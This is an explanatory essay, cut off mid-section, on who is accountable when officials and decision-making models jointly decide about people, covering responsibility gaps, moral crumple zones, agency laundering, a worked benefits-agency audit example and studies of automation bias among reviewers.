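# Who oversees the people who oversee decision-making models: accountability in high-stakes institutions

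## What does accountability mean when a person and a model decide together?

Many institutions now make decisions about people in two steps. A model, a computer program that sorts, scores or recommends based on data, produces an output, and an official or employee then decides whether to act on it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff screen cases with the help of risk scores that a model computes from administrative records. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives this as one example of a much wider practice. Police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the tool, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal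 data. Hospitals, lenders and recruiters have similar arrangements.

Having a person and a model decide together is appealing because the model handles the volume while the person stays in charge. But when a decision turns out to be wrong, it can be hard to establish who must answer for it. The person who approved it may have had little time and little information, and the managers who chose the model never saw the case. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better decisions and should not be used to deflect accountability for them.

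### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The political scientist Mark Bovens proposed a deliberately narrow definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and it has become a standard starting point for writing on algorithms. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole agency. The forum is whoever is owed the account, such as a manager, a court, an auditor or a parliament.

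Much of what is called accountability falls outside this definition. An agency that publishes its model's error rates is being transparent, but no particular body has to examine them. An agency that consults claimants before launching a system is inviting participation, whereas accountability concerns what the agency then did. Scholars disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some consider reporting and debate enough, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still often get people redress.

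The British exam grades of 2020 show how easily that last element can be left out. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students ended up with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Such a group can hear an explanation and form a view of it, but that view has consequences only if somebody else acts on it.

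Bovens's distinction between actor and forum also leaves unclear where the people affected by a decision belong. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds them as a third party, the public, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) go further in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, arguing that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum itself.

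Responsibility is a separate idea. To hold someone morally responsible for an outcome is to treat them as a fitting target of blame or praise, and causing the outcome is not enough to make them one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Blame may not be appropriate, even though they caused the explosion. Philosophers usually require that a person have enough control over the action and enough knowledge of what they are doing. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the same encyclopedia, sets out both conditions. A reviewer who approves a bad output under time pressure, from a screen that hides the reasons for it, may meet neither condition.

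Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* covers defective products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

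So a company may owe money for a harm that was nobody's fault. An official may also deserve blame for conduct that no court will ever examine. People can be accountable even before liability or blame is settled. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever sets an AI system to work owes an explanation of what it did, even when they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

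### The parties

A model cannot be an accountable actor in Bovens's sense because it cannot suffer consequences. People still blame computers, and in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this scapegoating as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues find that the four barriers still apply to systems that learn from data.

The reviewer checks the model's output in an individual case and can accept it or depart from it; a departure is an override. A manager supervises the reviewer, sets workloads and targets, and reads the statistics. Both work for the institution that chose to use the model and issues the decision in its own name. EU law calls that institution the deployer and calls the vendor, the company that builds or sells the model, the provider. The forums that can demand an account, such as courts, auditors and regulators, are outside the institution, as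 is the person whose benefit, job or liberty is at stake.

The reviewer is the easiest of these people to identify afterwards, because the approval bears their name, but they often had the least say in the decision. The EDPS observes that reviewers may hesitate to override a model because they fear what will happen if it proves right. Santoro describes an "oversight fallacy": the most important choices, about what the system should optimise, which data it uses and which trade-offs are acceptable, are made long before any reviewer sees an output. Many troubling results therefore come from a system that works exactly as its designers intended, and a reviewer looking for malfunctions will not find one.

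*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a case in which a loan-servicing AI system proposes freezing customers' accounts and a person reviews three hundred proposals a day. On this analysis, the institution remains accountable for the frozen accounts, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who, like this reviewer, takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

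An outside forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to the result that nobody can easily tell who did what. He describes four ways to deal with it. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its most senior official, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their own part. Judging each individual separately is the fairest option and needs by far the most information. Courts often hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that they do not have to work out what happened inside it.

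### Approving each output or watching many

The value of an approval depends on the reviewer's position in the process. Engineers and lawyers speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by whether the decision would take effect if the person did nothing. With a human in the loop, it would not, because every output waits for that person. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself, but the person can stop it or change its course.

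Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to draft letters demanding repayment. An official is a gate if no letter goes out until they sign it off, and a switch if letters go out after two days unless the official stops them. Baum and Laux treat these as different kinds of role, although an influential older scale of automation puts them on neighbouring rungs. The difference also affects what a forum will find when it later examines a wrong letter. Under the first arrangement somebody will have approved it, but under the second it may have gone out without anyone looking at it.

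Requiring a person to approve each decision may not be safer than having someone monitor the process. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), someone who clicks "approve" all day out of habit remains a necessary link in the process but provides no oversight. Oversight in Baum and Laux's sense requires preparation and the ability to notice problems and act on them, so competent monitoring of many cases can protect people better than perfunctory approval of each. Monitoring has its own weakness, because people must stay alert to a process in which they take no active part. Both arrangements are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny.

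Approving every action also becomes impractical once the system acts continuously. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose AI agent answers mail, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She gains nothing by delegating if she approves each action, but if she only reviews the totals later, she will miss harms that build up across many small steps. They propose that she set rules, limits and triggers for human intervention beforehand, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. She would then exercise almost all her judgement before and after the agent acts, and most of a forum's questions to her would be about those stages.

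A reviewer at a gate, whose approval completes the decision, helps to make the decision they are supposed to oversee. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes nobody else is available to oversee it, and recommend that an independent overseer at a higher level compensate for the reviewer's lack of distance from the decision.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe how such levels could fit together. They first separate a task from its oversight. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a program that highlights suspected bleeding on head scans. The program and the doctor who reads the scan carry out the task. Oversight is the deliberate work of people explicitly assigned to monitor that task and intervene to reduce its risks. It is judged by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They divide oversight into at least three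 layers.

Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they can do damage, as when a radiologist corrects an error in the program's report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns. Someone tracks the program's performance over many scans, notices that its accuracy is drifting, and retrains it or changes how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. People in each layer are meant to pass information to those in the others. The layers consist of roles, so one person may hold several.

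Each layer has something that its own members are badly placed to check. When a radiologist misses an error, the file usually shows only a report that doctor and program agreed on. Finding the error means rereading a batch of scans, which is systemic work. But the people who do systemic work also choose what to measure and how much error to tolerate, and they may be the same developers or managers whose project is under scrutiny. A compliance officer can question those choices, but depends largely on records the other layers produce and may well report to the same executives.

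Adding overseers does not automatically help either. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would dissipate between two formally designated overseers. They consider how to evaluate oversight an unsolved problem, because regulators' criteria are hard to turn into tests.

Government has long had this regress. Voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. As Bovens notes, everyone in the middle is both a forum, which hears accounts from those below, and an actor, who gives an account to those above. Only the voters and the civil servants, at either end, have a single role. The chain stops at the voters, but they are far from any individual case and know mostly what the people in between pass on.

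### A worked example

An invented example shows how much accountability depends on who can see what. A benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that may have been overpaid. It flags 5,000 claims, 4,000 correctly and 1,000 wrongly. Reviewers check every flag before the agency demands money back, and they reject half of the wrong flags and none of the right ones. That leaves 4,500 approved flags, 500 of them wrong, so one in nine demands goes to someone who owes nothing.

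The reviewers have been useful, since without them there would be 1,000 wrong demands. But a reviewer sees one case at a time, and although a fifth of the flags they receive are wrong, nothing shows which ones. A reviewer who approves a wrong flag will probably find out only if the claimant appeals and someone passes the result back.

The manager sees that reviewers overrode the model in 500 of 5,000 cases, a rejection rate of 10%. The model's error rate is 20%, but the manager could easily mistake the rejection rate for it, and the vendor will do so if overrides are its only feedback. The rejection rate also doesn't prove that the reviewers are paying attention, because quite different situations produce the same 10%.

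| What the reviewers do | Wrong flags among the 5,000 | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags approved | Errors expected in 200 approved flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch half (the example) | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 22 |
| Reject one flag in ten at random | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 900 | 40 |
| Catch a quarter | 2,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 | 67 |

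An auditor can tell these apart by drawing 200 approved flags at random and rechecking each against the full record. The expected number of errors is 200 × 500/4,500, or about 22, and roughly 95 in 100 such samples would contain between 14 and 31. Scaled up to all 4,500 approvals, that range gives an estimate of roughly 300 to 700 wrong demands. Even this rough estimate is enough to rule out the reassuring interpretation of the manager's 10%.

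Even so, the auditor does not yet know what share of errors the reviewers catch. To find out, the auditor also needs to sample the rejected flags and confirm that those rejections were correct. Neither sample would include overpaid claims that the model never flagged. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU bodies, covers some of this. It lists override frequency and error detection rate as separate measures, and suggests sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, for instance 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. Here a 10% sample would contain about 450 approvals, some 50 of them wrong, and 50 rejections. The EDPS also holds that a system which needs frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be in production, and a model that is wrong in a fifth of its flags may be such a system.

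The claimant may know at once that the demand is wrong but cannot tell whether it is a one-off error or one of 500. If one in ten of the 500 claimants appeals, a tribunal will see 50 cases, probably spread over months and several judges, and each case can look like an isolated mistake.

So the auditor is the first party with grounds to estimate that hundreds of the demands are wrong, but usually cannot stop them. Bovens writes that audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but that enforcement is left to a parliament, which can press the minister, who can press the heads of the agency. If the agency commissioned the audit privately, parliament may not be involved, and the managers who would have to act on the finding also decide who else can read it.

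## Who is to blame when both contributed to a wrong decision?

Suppose the audit of the benefits agency does reach parliament, and everyone accepts that about 500 people received demands for money they did not owe. A reviewer approved each demand, but the model had picked out the claims. A manager decided how many files reviewers should get through, an executive bought the system, and the vendor's engineers trained it. Each of these people can blame someone else with some justification.

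### Many hands

This is the problem of many hands that Bovens describes, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thought both distorted what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and willed.

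Thompson returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), which holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. More people meet these criteria when the outcome is described narrowly. Even if no individual caused an oil spill, somebody skipped a usual safety precaution when drilling the well. Executives also cannot plead ignorance just because they did not foresee which subordinate would cut which corner, since some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them.

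The same approach applies to the 500 demands. Someone set the reviewers' daily quota, and someone accepted the model without asking how often its flags were wrong, even though nobody decided to send wrong letters. A manager who gives tired people a stream of mostly correct outputs should expect them to stop looking closely.

Thompson concedes that the harm may exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. Others suspect that theorists are too quick to find such shortfalls. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that Thompson reached the original conclusion too quickly, and that the main problem is the method behind it.

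Thompson proposes appointing named people to monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects, so that next time it will be clear who neglected the job. This requires an honest investigation first. He criticises the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming no individuals. The commission attributed much to a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers no idea whose job to redesign. He admits it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more of them, and he wants the investigators to be accountable too.

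### The responsibility gap

Thompson wrote about organisations made up of people. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn create a harder problem, because there may be no human fault to divide.

He begins with the conditions of control and knowledge, and takes control to include a free choice between suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions show who had control. If a candle burns normally and the house catches fire, we blame the person who lit it, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias then adds five premises:

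1. Programmers have less and less control over what they make. They used to write every instruction, but they train a neural network by example and cannot read off what it has learned.
2. A machine's behaviour increasingly depends on the environment in which it works as well as on its original program.
3. A machine that must adapt has to go on learning while people use it, and learning by trial and error involves errors.
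4. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine has information that its operator lacks or because it handles too many variables too fast.
5. People will not give these machines up, since nothing simpler can do the work.

Machines will cause some harms that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could control. It would be unjust to blame either, but that leaves nobody to blame, and Matthias thinks traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close this gap.

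In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects the idea that adding a reviewer would close the responsibility gap. The program was intended for places without a specialist, and if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. A benefits agency, however, does have officials who can judge a claim, and needs the model because there are too many claims for them to judge unaided. How far the fourth premise holds there depends on how many reviewers the agency employs.

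The third premise also fits some models badly. A scoring model that does not learn between updates has an error rate that the institution can measure before relying on it. Matthias replies that statistics cannot rule out error in a particular case and so do not settle who is responsible for it. That is true of any single letter, but an agency that knows one flag in five is wrong, and sends out demands after a cursory check, has made a decision about all the letters at once.

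### Replies to the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects an assumption behind the argument for a responsibility gap, that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The head of a benefits agency is in a similar position, since they can suspend the model without having seen any of its flags.

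Daniel Tigard accepts that new machines may be hard to predict but denies that this creates a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technological entities, so he rejects Matthias's claim that existing practices cannot handle such machines. His reply may not help a claimant much, however. People can correct or withdraw a model, but it cannot answer to a forum in Bovens's sense, so somebody else still has to.

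In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in responsibility gaps, and that they have not made clear when a gap occurs or why it would matter. He is unconvinced by what he takes to be the two main worries, which concern the consequences of gaps and the moral rules of war. His doubt about whether gaps matter challenges Matthias's alarm about them, but not the premises from which Matthias draws it.

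The philosopher Trystan Goetze accepts much of the argument but thinks people can fill the gap by taking responsibility. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) starts from the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. Control may be missing when a system decides without anyone's approval, and knowledge when nobody can predict its output. A reviewer's signature appears to restore control but does not supply the missing knowledge. Goetze compares the system's developers and users to parents, whom we expect to apologise and put things right when a child misbehaves, even if we would not blame them as though they had done it themselves. Developers and deploying staff have a similar "moral entanglement" with the system, so Goetze thinks they should explain its decisions, correct its errors, and replace it if they cannot explain it. This offers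 the claimant a remedy only if people do take responsibility, and Goetze means it to accompany legal and professional rules.

This disagreement is partly about what the blame is for. Matthias asks who is responsible for one particular wrong output. He mentions that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue. Several of his critics are mainly interested in that issue, and they seem to have the stronger case for joint decisions in institutions. Some individual errors may be impossible to foresee, but adopting a model normally involves a contract, a budget and somebody's signature.

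### The moral crumple zone

People may blame someone even when nobody can fairly be blamed. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), one purpose of having a human in the loop is that somebody will bear the consequences of mistakes and therefore try to avoid them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, looks at the same arrangement from the operator's side. She took her term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

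One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors on its way from Rio de Janeiro to France. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to take control, without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, although a stalling aircraft needs its nose down. Another pushed it down, but the design of the controls gave neither any sign of what the other was doing. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct move set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

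French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification does not cover the handover itself, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. An institution reasons similarly if it considers its model safe because a reviewer could have rejected the output.

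Elish argues that operators receive more blame than their share of control justifies, even when they made the fatal error, as the pilots on Flight 447 did. She does not expect this to happen after every failure. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had established the cause. She thinks crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Wrong benefit demands usually come to light slowly, so newspapers may never single out a reviewer, but a manager with the reviewer's signed approval still could.

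### Agency laundering

A crumple zone can form by accident, but an institution can also deliberately use a model to hide its part in a decision. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes this practice. Its simplest example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, so she appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues protest, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

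Their definition has five conditions. The institution is morally responsible for some area of activity, gives a process or model a causal role in that area, and suggests that the process or model has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. In doing so, the institution obscures its own causal role, and it therefore fails to give an adequate account of what happened. The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would have had to account only for appointing it.

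They argue that the Houston school district meets all five conditions. From 2012 it rated teachers with a proprietary system that used their pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores. The district told them it would not correct an individual score because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change other teachers' scores. It defended the system as a reliable measure of student progress. But student progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on pupils' test scores. So the district gave the dismissed teachers an explanation that was probably wrong.

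Rubel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after reading a report with a computed risk score. They hold the judge answerable for the decision because the judge gave other reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court ruled that independent factors must support any use of such scores. They acknowledge that the judge might have been rationalising a conclusion drawn from the score. This is a serious weakness in the test, since a reviewer who has already seen the model's output can always write down reasons that sound independent.

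Rubel and colleagues also use the idea of laundering against Matthias, whose examples include a robot toy that learns to move faster and injures a child. If the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a child over, then claimed a responsibility gap because nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn, that claim would itself be laundering. They leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist.

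### Four minutes per file

A standard for how much control people ought to have makes it easier to judge whether a reviewer is a scapegoat. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons.

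Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

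A reviewer at the benefits agency might have four minutes per file. Deep in one file is a letter proving that the claimant reported a new job on time and owes nothing. If four minutes is long enough to read the model's summary but not to find the letter, the agency will send the same demand whether or not the letter exists. Four minutes might be enough for a shorter file.

If the reviewer doesn't know how often the model is wrong, tracing has to go further back, to whoever set the four-minute limit. Fischer and Ravizza similarly look to earlier actions. A ship's captain who is too drunk to steer may still be to blame for getting drunk. At four minutes each, the agency's 5,000 flags take about 333 hours to review, and allowing eight minutes would add another 333. At best, the extra time would expose all 500 wrong demands, which is 40 minutes of work for each one prevented. A manager who knew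 the error rate, did this calculation and kept the limit at four minutes would satisfy the tracing condition, so there would be somebody to blame. But the decisions would still fail to track the facts, so there would be too little control. If nobody did the calculation, Thompson's question would be whose job it was to do it.

None of this excuses the reviewer entirely. A reviewer who spends forty seconds on a file when four minutes are available is responsible for not using the remaining time. A reviewer who can see that the time limit is too short can report it, unless complaining would put their job at risk, in which case they can argue that they acted partly under compulsion.

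### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Institutions often want reviewers to feel responsible, hoping they will take more care. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this feeling changes when software narrows a person's choices. They analysed data from 274 people, recruited online, who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. When each video stopped, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from.

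In the first nine rounds, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Those with a single option decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, as expected, since that option was always correct. They also felt less responsible for the crash and felt they had been less able to prevent or understand it. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. Two options therefore seem to preserve the feeling of responsibility about as well as six, although the researchers planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects and may have missed a small decline.

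The results also show that people can feel more responsible for an outcome when they had a choice, even if no choice could have changed it. The experimenters had rigged the last round so that none of the options would save the drone, and no participant could have known this. Participants with several options still felt more responsible for the crash. On Thompson's criteria, ignorance would excuse every group equally.

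An institution could exploit this by giving reviewers a second option that achieves nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". The option to reject every action was probably one, because it could not rescue the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. Conversely, a reviewer who has ample time and a complete file but approves everything unread may feel no responsibility and still deserve blame.

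The study is less clear about who was assigned the missing responsibility. Participants' ratings of the developer did not differ between groups. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI in their abstract, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. The participants were also novices with nothing real at stake, and the AI made no mistakes before the final round. A fallible model would sometimes grey out the right option.

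### How much could the person have changed?

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how much the person can alter the result. It uses the concept of an oracle machine from the theory of computation, meaning a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (here, a human) and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program could still produce different outputs depending on the answer, and the power to stop the program does not count.

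| Arrangement | Real queries | Formal counterpart | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | The driver follows the proposed route or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the output | Many-one reduction | The driver chooses between the fastest and the most fuel-efficient route |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed beforehand | Turing reduction | The driver wants to visit a sibling, answers a series of questions and may end up taking the train |

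A total function produces an output for every input without help. A reduction solves one problem by using answers to another. A many-one reduction makes one query, at the end, while a Turing reduction can make repeated queries and do further work with each answer.

Under Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, a benefits reviewer who can only approve or reject a letter does trivial monitoring, because the reviewer can't change the content of the decision. Baum and Laux would call the same reviewer a gate, because the decision needs the reviewer. "Trivial" refers only to the computation. For a claimant who owes nothing, all that matters is that someone stops the letter, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a process can be crucial for safety.

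They favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to contribute their judgement and notice problems. But they claim that it brings an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and attributing legal responsibility for it. With endpoint action, it is fairly easy to say what the human did, but that person may be judging a score without knowing how it was produced. Involved interaction lets the person see and steer more of the process, but each answer they give affects the program's next question, which in turn affects their next answer. Afterwards, it may be impossible to work out whose contribution led to the error.

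The difficulty is real, but the argument does not show that it is "unavoidable". The formal part shows that a process with more queries can take more paths, which makes it harder to predict. Chiodo and colleagues then equate predicting what will happen with explaining what has happened. A log of the exchange would at least record which path the process took, and an investigator might rerun the process with one answer changed. Chiodo and colleagues reply that even complete logs may not reveal how much each contribution mattered. That is plausible for a long conversation with a language model, but less so when a reviewer answers five fixed questions about a claim.

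Attributing an action to someone also does not show that they deserve the blame. One of Chiodo and colleagues' examples of endpoint action is the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019, which did not involve AI. The alarm message did not specify exactly where the fire was. The employee monitoring the system was unsupervised and on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic, and then he called his manager, who did not answer. More than thirty minutes passed between the first alert and the call to the fire brigade. It is easy to establish that the employee did not make that call sooner, but other people had decided what information the alarm would give, how much training he would get and that he would work alone.

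## Can reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

In the worked example, the benefits agency's reviewers caught half of the wrong flags and never rejected a correct one. Both figures are made up, and the people who write rules on human review rarely have real ones. They usually assume that someone who looks at a model's output can tell whether it is wrong.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined that assumption. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world and sorted them by the kind of oversight they prescribe. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion over the decision. The other seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful", as a Washington State law does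 for the review of government decisions based on facial recognition.

Green thinks all three approaches fail. An institution can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign them, and the restriction rarely applies in courts and child welfare, where a person usually made the final decision already. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human to review their case, but only those who know about this right will use it, and the harm continues while they wait. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green finds that they mostly don't.

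None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely. Green finds three requirements in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the model, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. Judges can already disagree. Explanations of a model's output are the usual aid to understanding, but in experiments they have not helped people use the output better and have sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. People also tend to rely on the output even after they have been trained and explicitly told to verify it.

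He concludes that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He would require agencies, before adopting a system, to produce evidence that their reviewers improve decisions. He also says that how much review could improve is an open empirical question. Later research is more mixed, partly because reviewers can fail in two opposite ways, and a remedy for one can worsen the other.

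### Accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission), as when a benefits reviewer approves a wrong flag. It can also lead them to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission), as when an official overlooks an obvious overpayment that the model did not flag. Green cites police in London who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

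The most alarming figures come from older laboratory work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

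The product did not exist, and the researchers made it look reliable at first, so these figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists miss errors at work. Many other experiments have the further weakness of testing online workers, who gain by finishing quickly and have no stake in questions such as whether an offender would reoffend. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers, while all four of the others tested specialists on tasks from their own field.

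Some recent experiments are more reassuring. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant recommended whether a case met each legal requirement, and reviewers decided for themselves. They caught most of its mistakes. They sometimes followed a wrong recommendation where unaided reviewers had got the answer right, but the correct recommendations helped them more than the wrong ones hurt. They generally did better than both unaided reviewers and the assistant alone.

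*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification by themselves, then saw advice and could change their answer. One group switched to follow incorrect AI advice about 4% of the time, and the other about 9%. Committing to an answer first may have helped, and Green lists this among the more promising ways to improve review. At most institutions, however, reviewers see the model's output before forming a view. The experiment also measured only errors of commission.

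The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so required extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports the experiment in detail, adds that participants with the least favourable view of AI changed more labels, including some that were right, but were still more accurate overall. A little distrust seems to have helped in this task, where the labels had clear right answers, but it might do more harm where the truth is harder to establish.

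In medicine, the accuracy of diagnoses made with a model's help depends heavily on the quality of its advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct diagnosis ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. So the doctors who gain most from a model are also poorly placed to check it. An institution that hires junior reviewers because the model will support them should expect the same problem.

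Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people relied more and more over time on tools that gave direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. When such a tool later went wrong, its users were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Good performance by reviewers during a trial period is therefore weak evidence of how they will perform a year later.

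### Overriding right outputs

A reviewer who rejects a model's output may be correcting an error or introducing one. It is often impossible to tell which from the outcome, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail against a model's advice, nobody will find out whether that person would have turned up for trial if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which the paper defines as missing court or being arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

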